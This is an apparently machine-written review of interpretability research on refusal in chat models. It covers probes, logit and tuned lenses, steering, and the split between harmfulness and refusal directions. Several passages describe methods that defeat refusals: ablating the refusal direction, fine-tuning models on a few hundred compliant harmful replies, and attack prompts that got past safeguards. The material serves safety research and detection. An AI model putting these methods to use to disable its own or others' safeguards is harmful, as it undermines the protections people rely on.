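# Probing aligned language models for harmful knowledge hidden behind refusals

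## Refusal, hidden states and the tools that read them

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests. When a model refuses, it withholds what the user asked for, but its reply doesn't show what it computed before answering. Since 2024, researchers have tried to find out by reading the internal vectors of models that refuse. Most of their tools come from earlier work on grammar in language models, where researchers had already found limits to what such readings can show.

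In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) asked three openly downloadable chat models what percentage of people in each of 939 occupations have a substance abuse problem. Google's gemma-2-9b-it refused every time, while Yi-6B-Chat, from the Chinese company 01.AI, refused about a quarter of the time.

When gemma-2-9b-it refuses to give a figure for accountants, it may have no figure because its training didn't leave it with one. It may also compute a figure while processing the question and refuse anyway. Or its weights may be able to produce a figure, but this prompt never triggers that computation because the refusal starts first. The user sees the same reply in all three cases. In the first case the model has nothing to leak, but in the other two it may give a figure if the question is reworded or the model is trained further.

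"Figure" here means the number a model gives, right or wrong, once something bypasses its refusal. Shrivastava and Holtzman were looking for that number, and they neither had nor wanted true values for these attributes.

### Hidden states and refusal training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers (4,096 is a common size), and passes that vector through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state, also called an activation. Each layer adds something to the vector it receives:

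$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Attention and a feed-forward network together produce the added part $F_\ell$. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward network processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get a score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The model has therefore computed a hidden state at every layer for every token of the request before the first word of a refusal appears.

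Pretraining on large amounts of text yields a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to refuse. Developers then train it on example replies and with reinforcement learning to follow instructions and decline some of them. This can take little training. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen1.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters for a single pass on safe replies to 1,000 prompts, after which the models almost never complied with the harmful requests in the HarmBench test set. This kind of training compares the model's words with those of the safe reply and does not look at what the hidden states contain. It might therefore erase the harmful answer or only cover it up, and we cannot tell which from the refusal rate.

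To refuse the right requests, a model has to recognise them, so its hidden states must contain some information about the danger. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish recognising a hazard from having access to harmful goals and methods. A hidden state that shows that a request concerns fraud may contain no information beyond what was already in the prompt.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict some property from hidden states. Shrivastava and Holtzman gave each model a neutral sentence, "This document describes", followed by the name of an occupation, a country or a person, and saved the hidden state of the last token at every layer. Stack $n$ such states as the rows of a matrix $X$, with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, and put the $n$ numbers to predict into a vector $y$. In their case $y$ held the figures that the models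 had given once past their refusals. The probe is then a ridge regression:

$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

For a new hidden state $h$, the probe predicts $h \cdot \hat{w}$. This is ordinary least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. The list of countries has 222 entries while a hidden state has thousands of dimensions, so $X^\top X$ has no inverse and infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data equally well. The penalty selects one with small weights. Shrivastava and Holtzman chose $\lambda$ by leave-one-out cross-validation (fit on all examples but one, test on that one, repeat), trained a separate probe for each layer, and scored each probe by the correlation between its predictions and the models' figures for names outside the training set.

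The neutral sentence is a clever choice, but it limits what a good score can show. If a probe can predict the refused figure from the model's hidden state as it processes "This document describes accountants", it is much less likely that the model simply lacks one. The other two possibilities stay open, because the model is not refusing anything when it processes that sentence.

### Logit lens and tuned lens

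A probe needs labels, so the researcher has to decide beforehand what to look for. A lens instead uses a hidden state from an intermediate layer to rank all the words in the vocabulary, and the researcher can look at which words rank high.

The oldest is the logit lens, which Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, credit to the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, who introduced it on GPT-2 in 2020. The model's final scores, written from layer $\ell$ onwards, are

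$$\text{LayerNorm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{\ell'=\ell}^{L} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big] W_U$$

where LayerNorm rescales the vector to a standard size. The logit lens sets the whole sum to zero, as if the remaining layers had nothing to add:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\, W_U$$

The logit lens works on GPT-2, where the middle layers already give sensible guesses that gradually approach the final one, but it works badly on several other models. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers the top-ranked word was often the input token. Even when the logit lens is usable, it is biased towards some words over others. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average word probabilities differed from those of the final layer by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ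 by 0.0068 bits.

Belrose and colleagues' repair, the tuned lens, learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ for each layer, which translate that layer's coordinates into those of the last:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

They fit both by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, \text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\big]$$

where $p_{\text{final}}$ is the model's own final prediction and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The target is whatever the model goes on to predict, true or false. Compared with a probe that learns from outside labels, the translator therefore has little incentive to pick up facts that the model lacks.

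The same design has a drawback when the model refuses a question. At the last token before the reply, the final prediction is the first word of a refusal, such as "I". A lens trained on refused prompts will learn to map middle-layer states to "I" at the earliest layer it can. Training doesn't reward the translator $A_\ell$ for keeping information about accountants that has no effect on that next word, so $A_\ell$ may discard it. The lens could then fail to show the figure even when the model has it.

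Belrose and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem by training on ordinary pretraining-style text. They also found that a lens trained on the base model LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model built from it, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On general text, its predictions were at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final output, and on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness there was no significant difference. So researchers can train a lens on a model without refusal training and use it on a chat model built from that model. But the comparison measured how closely the lens matched the final output, not how well it recovered information that the final output leaves out.

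In a more encouraging experiment, BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models received a few worked examples with wrong answers, followed by a new question. A lens trained to match the models' final predictions recovered better answers from an early layer than the models went on to give, and accuracy fell to chance by the last layer. The parallel with refusal is loose because these were small base models misled by bad examples, but the result shows that training a lens this way does not force its readings of every middle layer to resemble the final output.

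When a lens shows a word from the refused answer ranking high in a middle layer, but the word is missing from the final prediction, the difference needs an explanation. Failing to find such a word shows little. Even a hit is only a single word, and it may reflect the topic of the request. The same limit applies to the Jacobian lens, a newer variant that translates hidden states using the network's own derivatives.

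### Steering

Probes and lenses only read. Steering intervenes: a researcher adds a vector to the hidden states during a run and watches how behaviour changes.

$$h_\ell' = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

The vector $v$ is usually the difference between two averages, for instance the mean hidden state over prompts with some property minus the mean over prompts without it. The refusal direction is a vector of this kind. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength. If adding $v$ shifts the output in the expected way, and adding a random vector of the same length does not, then the later layers respond to that direction. It is less certain that they normally rely on it, since a large $\alpha$ can push hidden states far from any the model produces by itself.

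Shrivastava and Holtzman point to earlier work in which interventions on hidden states changed whether a model refused. They infer that the interventions change only the part concerned with refusal and leave the underlying information intact. That is plausible, but a model that stops refusing might simply start making things up, and one would have to check its answers to know.

### Four claims

Papers on hidden knowledge tend to slide between several statements that need different evidence:

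1. The information is decodable: an outside tool can recover it from hidden states.
2. The model supplies the information, and the probe has not learned it from its own training labels.
3. The model uses the information when it produces some output.
4. The model could state a correct and complete answer.

A high probe score alone supports only the claim that the information can be decoded from the model's hidden states. Steering and erasure provide evidence about whether the model uses that information. Showing that the model can produce the answer requires obtaining one and grading it. The accountants example makes the need for this test easy to underrate, because the whole answer there is one number, and a probe that predicts the number has predicted the answer. A refused request for a procedure calls for many steps in the right order, so recovering the topic or a few of the ingredients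 falls far short of showing that the model could write out the procedure.

### Random labels and control tasks

Suppose a researcher has 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, and saves one hidden state of 4,096 numbers for each. The matrix $X$ is now 200 by 4,096. Unless some of the states happen to be exact combinations of others, the 200-by-200 matrix $XX^\top$ has an inverse, and for any labels $y$ whatsoever the weights

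$$w = X^\top (X X^\top)^{-1} y$$

give $Xw = y$ exactly. The researcher could toss a coin for every prompt, call heads "harmful", and still end up with a probe that is 100% accurate on those 200 prompts. All $2^{200}$ possible labellings work equally well, so accuracy on the training prompts means nothing here. On 100 fresh prompts with fresh coin tosses, the same probe would score about 50%, give or take 5 points, and 90% would be far beyond luck. Hence only accuracy on held-out prompts, which the probe did not see in training, counts. (A researcher who tries forty layers and reports the best held-out score gives some of that protection back.)

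Held-out accuracy has a hole of its own, which Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, exposed with an experiment on parts of speech. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for the grammatical tag of each word in a sentence. Then they built a control task: for each word in the vocabulary they drew one of the 45 tags at random and kept it fixed, so that a given word always had the same meaningless tag. Nothing about grammar helps with that. A probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising the tag that goes with it. They defined selectivity as

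$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe got 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger one did almost as well on the random tags, even in sentences it had not seen, because the words in them had appeared in training. Limiting the probes to ten dimensions raised selectivity to 33.0 for the linear probe and 16.6 for the larger one, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. ELMo's first layer was 0.6 points more accurate than its second but 5.4 points less selective.

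*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks with random labels do not resemble language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it a single tag, so the best solution is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the hidden states, which measures the effort of extraction directly and removes the need to tune the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe built from prompts scored 74.48% on a control task, less than 20 points below its score on the real task, although it had appeared highly selective in other tests. The paper suggests that the hidden states help with the control task because they carry the identity of each word. If so, researchers cannot attribute the whole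 control score to the probe.

These problems don't invalidate probing, but a researcher has to build the control around the particular shortcut that might explain the result. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, uses probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the success labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat that control by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

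The same method could work for the question about occupations. A probe for substance abuse figures might instead be detecting how well a job pays. To check, researchers could shuffle the figures among jobs with similar pay and train a second probe on the shuffled figures. If the first probe was detecting only pay, the second should do just as well.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, presents selectivity as the standard check and goes too far in taking a high value to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". A high value against random labels rules out memorisation, but a probe that detects pay instead of the target property would also pass that test easily.

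### Decodable but unused

Even if a probe is sound and the information it finds comes from the model, the model may not use that information. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using 69,652 pairs with every main verb in the past tense. Tense could not help with the task, since it never varied. A probe then had to tell past from present in other sentences, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. It was right 82.79% of the time with one of the encoders, compared with 82.93% for an encoder trained on equally many ordinary pairs.

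Much of that information came from the pretrained word vectors used to initialize the encoders. In a companion comparison on the full training data, starting the same type of encoder from random vectors lowered its result from 82.48% to 61.4%, which is still above chance. Ravichander and colleagues also used an artificial task with strings of letters, where a probe could detect a letter that they had inserted at random and that had no bearing on the answer. They conclude that a probe cannot show what a model relies on, and that a negative result may be more informative than a positive one.

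Ravichander and colleagues used small encoders that predate today's chat models, so their percentages may not carry over, but their logic does. They treated information left over from pretraining as contamination in their measurements, whereas researchers studying what survives refusal training want to measure that information. For this purpose, it counts as retained even if the model never uses it.

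Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe for a property, then removed the directions it relied on from the hidden states. They repeated this with new probes until none could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well the language model BERT still predicted words, compared with about 94% accuracy when intact. Because any damage to a hidden state may hurt prediction, they also removed the same number of random directions as a control.

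| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.00 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.50 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named entity | 93.53 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
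| End of phrase | 83.09 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

Part of speech clearly matters, because removing the coarse tags lowered accuracy by 32 points, while random removal lowered it by fewer than 5. A probe could find phrase boundaries well above the 59% that guessing achieves, yet removing them did no harm. The large drop for grammatical relations is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing them took away 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states, and removing any 738 ruins the model.

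Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage caused by removing the property. Six properties are too few to settle the matter, so the phrase boundaries are better evidence, though that result depends on the setting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's own training, removing phrase boundaries lowered BERT's score by about 1 point out of 58. They also suggest that BERT may use the boundaries in an earlier layer than the one they edited. This kind of experiment can therefore show only that a property is unused from the edited layer onward, for the task tested.

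The method is hard to apply to a model that refuses to answer. If a researcher erases every direction that predicts the figure for accountants and asks the question again, gemma-2-9b-it will presumably refuse as before, because the refusal never depended on the figure. To find out whether the model uses the figure, the researcher has to measure the effect on some other behaviour that ought to depend on it, such as which of two occupations the model ranks higher.

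## Harmfulness and refusal as two separate signals

In 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction in a chat model's hidden states largely controls whether it refuses. They found this direction in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters by comparing the average hidden states for harmful and harmless requests. Removing it made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones as well. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

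The added vector may have made Gemma treat yoga as a harmful topic, or it may only have started a refusal, for which Gemma then had to give a reason. The comparison couldn't separate these explanations because the models normally refused nearly every harmful request and accepted nearly every harmless one. The vector from the harmless average to the harmful average was therefore also the vector from accepted requests to refused ones.

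According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), later papers often assumed that the refusal direction represented harm. If so, getting a model to comply would also remove its signal that the request is dangerous, leaving little for a probe to find. Zhao and colleagues tested this assumption on three chat models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B) by finding harmful requests that the models answered and harmless ones that they refused. For example, Llama 3 refused to answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", although a strangle is an ordinary trade in stock options.

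### Four groups of requests at two tokens

A chat model's template surrounds the user's request with special tokens that mark where the request ends and where the reply should begin. Zhao and colleagues read the hidden states at the last token of the request and the last token before the reply. Both positions have access to the whole request through attention.

At each place and each layer they averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that the model refused, and separately those of harmless requests that it accepted. Any other hidden state $h$ at layer $\ell$ then gets a score:

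$$s_\ell(h) = \cos\big(h,\ \mu_\ell^{\text{refused harmful}}\big) - \cos\big(h,\ \mu_\ell^{\text{accepted harmless}}\big)$$

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point the same way, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. If a hidden state has a cosine of 0.8 with the average for refused harmful requests and 0.7 with the average for accepted harmless ones, its score is the difference, 0.1, and it counts as closer to the harmful requests. A negative score would mean it is closer to the harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues then scored the requests that the models had handled wrongly to see which average they were closer to.

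| Requests | At the last token of the request | At the last token before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Closer to refused harmful | Closer to accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to accepted harmless | Closer to refused harmful |

At the last token of the request, the pattern held across the layers of all three models. At the last token before the reply, it appeared from early layers onward in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also tested the tokens between these two positions and two earlier tokens. Averaged over layers 9 to 20, both groups were sorted by harm in every model only at the last token of the request.

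The right-hand column is no surprise, since the model is about to produce the first word of a refusal or of an answer. The left-hand column shows that the hidden state at the end of the request contains something other than the decision to refuse that separates the requests. That something may not be harm, because the groups came from different datasets. The refused harmful requests came from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, but the models refused almost everything in those collections, so Zhao and colleagues needed SORRY-Bench to find enough harmful requests that the models accepted. All the refused harmless requests came from XSTest, a set of innocent questions with words like "kill" and "strangle", and the accepted harmless group included the rest of XSTest. A refused XSTest question might therefore lie near the harmless average because it is written like many of the questions in the accepted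 harmless group.

### The angle between the two directions

From averages of this kind Zhao and colleagues computed two vectors for each layer:

$$v_{\text{harm}} = \mu^{\text{harmful}} - \mu^{\text{harmless}} \quad \text{(last token of the request)}$$

$$v_{\text{ref}} = \mu^{\text{refused}} - \mu^{\text{accepted}} \quad \text{(last token before the reply)}$$

On Llama 2, the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction had an average cosine of about 0.1, so they are nearly at right angles. By comparison, new requests that the model refused had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and requests that it accepted had an average of −0.14. The two directions still overlap somewhat more than unrelated vectors would, since two random vectors of 4,096 numbers typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$ in magnitude.

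Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found much the same in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was 0.16, and the harmfulness direction separated harmful from harmless requests by about five standard deviations. But when both directions were taken at the end of the request, their cosine was 0.977. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this to the prompts, because the harmful requests are mostly the refused ones and the two subtractions therefore give almost the same vector at the same token. A low cosine between vectors from different tokens might then reflect a difference between the tokens and have little to do with harm or refusal.

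In the defence paper *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted harmfulness and refusal directions from both the request and the first 32 tokens of the reply. At layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, the two harmfulness directions were aligned with each other and nearly at right angles to the refusal directions. If the choice of token fully explained the separation between harmfulness and refusal, the two harmfulness directions should have differed too.

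But the separation holds only in part of the network. Around layer 12, all four directions lay close to a single axis. Chua and colleagues found separable directions in five model families, but the separation always depended on depth. An average over all layers, like the 0.1 for Llama 2, hides that dependence. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), which studies attacks spread over several messages, also finds weak cosines between harmfulness directions and directions related to refusal. It calls the two "partially distinct", which seems about right.

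### The reply inversion task

Adding either vector to the hidden states can make a model refuse harmless requests. On Llama 3, steering with the harmfulness direction at the best layer produced a refusal rate of 94%, and steering with the refusal direction produced 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on Llama 2 and Qwen2. These refusal rates can't show whether the two vectors do different things, because the model gives the same reply whether steering makes it represent the request as harmful or only makes it more likely to refuse.

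Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the two would give different replies. With a harmless request about how to kill the lights in a room, it goes like this:

1. The prompt states what the user wants and then adds a question: "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'".
2. Without steering, the model should answer "No", since switching off lights harms nobody. "No" is also the kind of word that opens a refusal.
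3. The researchers add the harmfulness direction. If it carries the idea of harm, the model should now rate the request as harmful and answer "Certainly", which sounds like agreement.
4. They run the prompt again with the refusal direction. If this vector also carries the idea of harm, the answer should again change to "Certainly". If it only makes refusing words more likely, the answer should stay "No".

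They also subtracted the vectors and repeated the test with harmful requests, for which the unsteered answer should be "Certainly". The table compares the predictions with the results on Qwen2.

| Request | Steering | If the vector carries harm | If it only favours refusing words | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add harmfulness direction | Certainly | No | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Add refusal direction | Certainly | No | Generally stays "No" |
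| Harmless | Subtract refusal direction | No | Certainly | Tends towards "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Subtract harmfulness direction | No | Certainly | Shifts to "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract refusal direction | No | Certainly | Does not shift to "No" |

This intervention is better evidence than the clustering. A cluster can form around anything that correlates with harm in the data, including the last punctuation mark, even if the model doesn't use it. Here, changing the hidden state changes the answer, so later layers must respond to the vector. A general disturbance of the model can't easily produce the whole pattern, because the two accounts predict opposite words. It is also hard to see why a vector encoding only the difference between a question mark and a full stop would make the model call a request about lights harmful.

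A "No" that stays "No" is weaker evidence, because we would also see it if the refusal direction had no effect. The third row is stronger evidence, because there the refusal direction shifts the answer the opposite way from what the harm account predicts.

The comparison is flawed, though, because Zhao and colleagues added the two directions to different tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question about harm, so that it would act on the request itself. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to every token of the prompt, including the special tokens just before the reply. A vector added that late could easily affect the first word of the reply directly. The refusal direction's weak effect on the request's tokens does fit the idea that refusal takes shape later, but applying both vectors to the same tokens would be a cleaner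 test. The researchers also had to reword the question for Llama 3, since smaller models sometimes ignored it and responded to the original request.

In a follow-up, Reblitz-Richardson steered models along the harmfulness direction, which reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's judgments and, at first, 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's. The Llama result did not hold up in a stricter test that used a random vector of equal length as the control. In that test, steering along the harmfulness direction reversed none of Llama's judgments and moved its answers towards "safe". The stricter evidence for a direction that represents the concept of harm therefore comes mainly from Qwen models.

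If the refusal direction carries only surface signals, removing it should not affect moral judgment. Reblitz-Richardson found little effect in OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, where accuracy on moral judgments went from 0.75 to 0.73. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.604, while removing random directions left it at about 0.747. At least in that model, the direction that controls refusal overlaps with something the model uses to judge right and wrong.

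### What the harmfulness score does when a model complies

To follow individual requests, Zhao and colleagues averaged the score $s_\ell$ at the last token of the request over all $L$ layers:

$$\Delta_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} s_\ell(h_\ell)$$

They call this score the model's belief about harm, though it is only a difference between cosine similarities. They call a matching score at the last token before the reply the model's belief about refusal. On Llama 2, the two scores rose and fell together for requests that the model handled correctly. Harmless requests that it refused had low harmfulness scores. Many, though not all, of the harmful requests that it accepted had positive harmfulness scores.

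The researchers also looked at three kinds of attack prompts that had got past the models' refusals. Refusal scores generally fell below zero, while harmfulness scores in some cases stayed high. With one kind of attack, some harmfulness scores turned negative too. Whether the harmfulness signal remains when a model complies therefore depends partly on the kind of attack.

Latent Guard uses the score to detect harmful requests. It classifies a request as harmful if $\Delta_{\text{harm}}$ is positive and harmless if it is negative. The averages used in the score come from just 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content. The table gives the percentage that each classified correctly.

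| Model under test | Detector | Attack prompts, kind A | Kind B | Kind C | Harmless but refused | Harmful but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Llama Guard 3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
| Llama 2 | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3 | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2 | 6.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3 | Latent Guard | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 78.5 | 59.3 |
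| Qwen2 | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8 | 17.8 | 91.4 | 50.0 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2 | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 | 91.6 | 54.6 |

This is impressive for a detector built from 200 examples. But only the last column bears on whether a complying model still represents a request as harmful, and the three models differ a lot there. On Llama 2, Latent Guard flagged 93.9% of the harmful requests that the model had accepted. On Llama 3 it flagged 59.3% and on Qwen2 only 54.6%, fewer than Llama Guard did.

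Latent Guard's score carries information on both Llama 3 and Qwen2, even though those two figures are close to 50%. Random guessing would flag harmless requests just as often as harmful ones, but Latent Guard flagged only 8.4% of the harmless requests that Qwen2 had refused and 21.5% of those that Llama 3 had refused. Still, about 41% of the accepted harmful requests on Llama 3 and 45% on Qwen2 lay closer to the harmless average. The claim that a complying model still "believes" the request is harmful therefore describes Llama 2 well, but holds only about half the time for the two newer models.

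The simplest explanation for the other half is that the models complied because nothing in their hidden states marked the requests as harmful. SORRY-Bench covers 44 classes of request, and models often accept some of them, so the harm of some of these requests may be debatable. The threshold may also be in the wrong place. Zhao and colleagues chose zero because it is natural, and they say the best value may differ. If so, the models could retain more of the harmfulness signal than the table suggests. However, the results favor Latent Guard in one respect, because the researchers added some accepted harmful requests, or refused ones from SORRY-Bench, to the examples used to compute the harmful average. They did this because it improved the results, and Latent Guard often did much worse on data from other sources.

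The pattern also appears in *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that can skip some of their layers, which looked for a danger signal in the middle of the network. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 had a positive signal at layer 20 and still led to a harmful answer. So a readable signal doesn't guarantee a refusal, though we can't tell from this figure what share of all the harmful answers came with such a signal.

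In Chua and colleagues' experiments, some attack prompts suppressed the harmfulness signal while the model processed the request, and the signal appeared only once the model was writing its reply. They conclude that the model knows what it is producing. But by then the text already contains harmful words, and the hidden states may reflect those words just as they would if someone else had written them. The late signal is therefore weak evidence that the model represented the request as harmful when it began to answer.

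Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned models to comply, using between 50 and 400 harmful requests paired with compliant replies. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness score for these requests hardly changed, regardless of the number of training examples. This is good evidence that a model's behaviour can change without changing the score. The result is not very surprising, because training on a few hundred compliant replies puts little pressure on the model to change how it represents the request.

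In the same models, Zhao and colleagues also computed the vector, at the last token before the reply, from ordinary harmless requests to the harmful requests that the model now accepted. The model answered both groups, so if this position reflected only the decision to refuse, the vector should have been unrelated to refusal. Adding it to harmless requests still produced high refusal rates, though the effect was slightly weaker after more training. Fine-tuning had apparently left much of the refusal signal in place, along with the model's knowledge of harm, and changed how the model used that signal.

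### Harm features that feed refusal features

Averages over hundreds of prompts may blend several things into one vector. A sparse autoencoder tries to take them apart. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) describes it as a network that learns to compress and reconstruct hidden states while most of its internal units stay at zero:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\, h), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z$$

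Training makes $\hat{h}$ close to $h$, while the function $f$ keeps most entries of the list $z$ at zero. Each entry switches one fixed vector, called a feature, on or off, and researchers then look at which texts activate that feature. This method needs no labels, unlike a probe.

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used this method on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they took the features closest to the refusal direction and kept those with the largest estimated effect on the first word of the reply. They used the term "refusal features" for features that appeared in all seven categories (seven features in Gemma, ten in Llama) and "harm features" for those specific to some categories.

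Then they damped the harm features and measured how far the refusal features fell at the special tokens before the reply:

$$\text{suppression} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

where $A$ is the strength of the refusal features. Suppression was 0.48 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama. When Yeo and colleagues damped random features instead, a set 100 times larger, it was 0.05 and 0.19. The probability that the reply would begin with "I", the usual start of a refusal, dropped by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for random features.

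Features tied to particular kinds of harm come first and drive the features that produce a refusal. This order, which the angle between two vectors can't show, is consistent with the results from the two token positions, where harm is readable at the end of the request and refusal afterwards.

The feature labels are less certain than the measurements. A feature for harm in general would also appear in all seven categories, and Yeo and colleagues would have labeled it a refusal feature. They also considered only features close to the refusal direction, which excluded harm features that resemble it less. They warn that their small sets may omit relevant features. Their autoencoders were trained on base models, although checks suggested that the autoencoders also worked on the chat models.

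How much of the refusal comes from harm seems to vary between model families. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the hidden states between matched pairs of requests in OLMo-3 and measured how much of the change in refusal and in moral judgment transferred. Swapping from 1 to 16 morality-related directions transferred up to 66% of the effect on judgment but at most 27% of the effect on refusal, about as much as the harmfulness direction alone could account for. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal and judgment transferred about equally, at 85% and 79%. The OLMo-3 result is tentative because it comes from 42 pairs, the confidence interval for the difference between judgment and refusal includes zero, and the model refused only about 17% of even the most severe requests in a separate test of harmful intent.

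*Knowing without Acting* (2026) tested the link in the other direction by strongly amplifying a model's recognition of harm. Refusals did not increase when the parts of the network that carry refusal were disabled. Zhao and colleagues left the rest of the network intact and got refusal rates of up to 94% on Llama 3 using the harmfulness direction. The two results are consistent if recognizing harm leads to refusal only through a separate, later step. Yeo and colleagues found the same order.

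### More than one refusal direction

So far "the refusal direction" has meant a single vector. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for sets of vectors $b_1, \dots, b_k$, all at right angles to each other, such that every mixture

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_k b_k, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

controls refusal. Such a set of mixtures is called a cone. The search found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models it covered, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. This doesn't contradict Arditi and colleagues, since one vector from the cone can be enough to control a model. But it weakens the argument from angles. A cosine of 0.1 between the harmfulness direction and one refusal vector leaves open how much the harmfulness direction overlaps with other vectors that also control refusal.

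Refusal directions also differ by the reason for refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found that their directions were geometrically distinct, but steering along any of them gave almost the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Its sparse autoencoder analysis suggests that this is because all categories share a core of features, alongside others specific to particular categories.

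Zhao and colleagues sorted harmful requests by type of harm and found the opposite contrast. In Qwen2, the refusal direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.89 with the refusal directions for other types. The corresponding average for the harmfulness directions was 0.6. Both results can hold because the other study sorted refusals by their reason, while Zhao and colleagues sorted only harmful requests.

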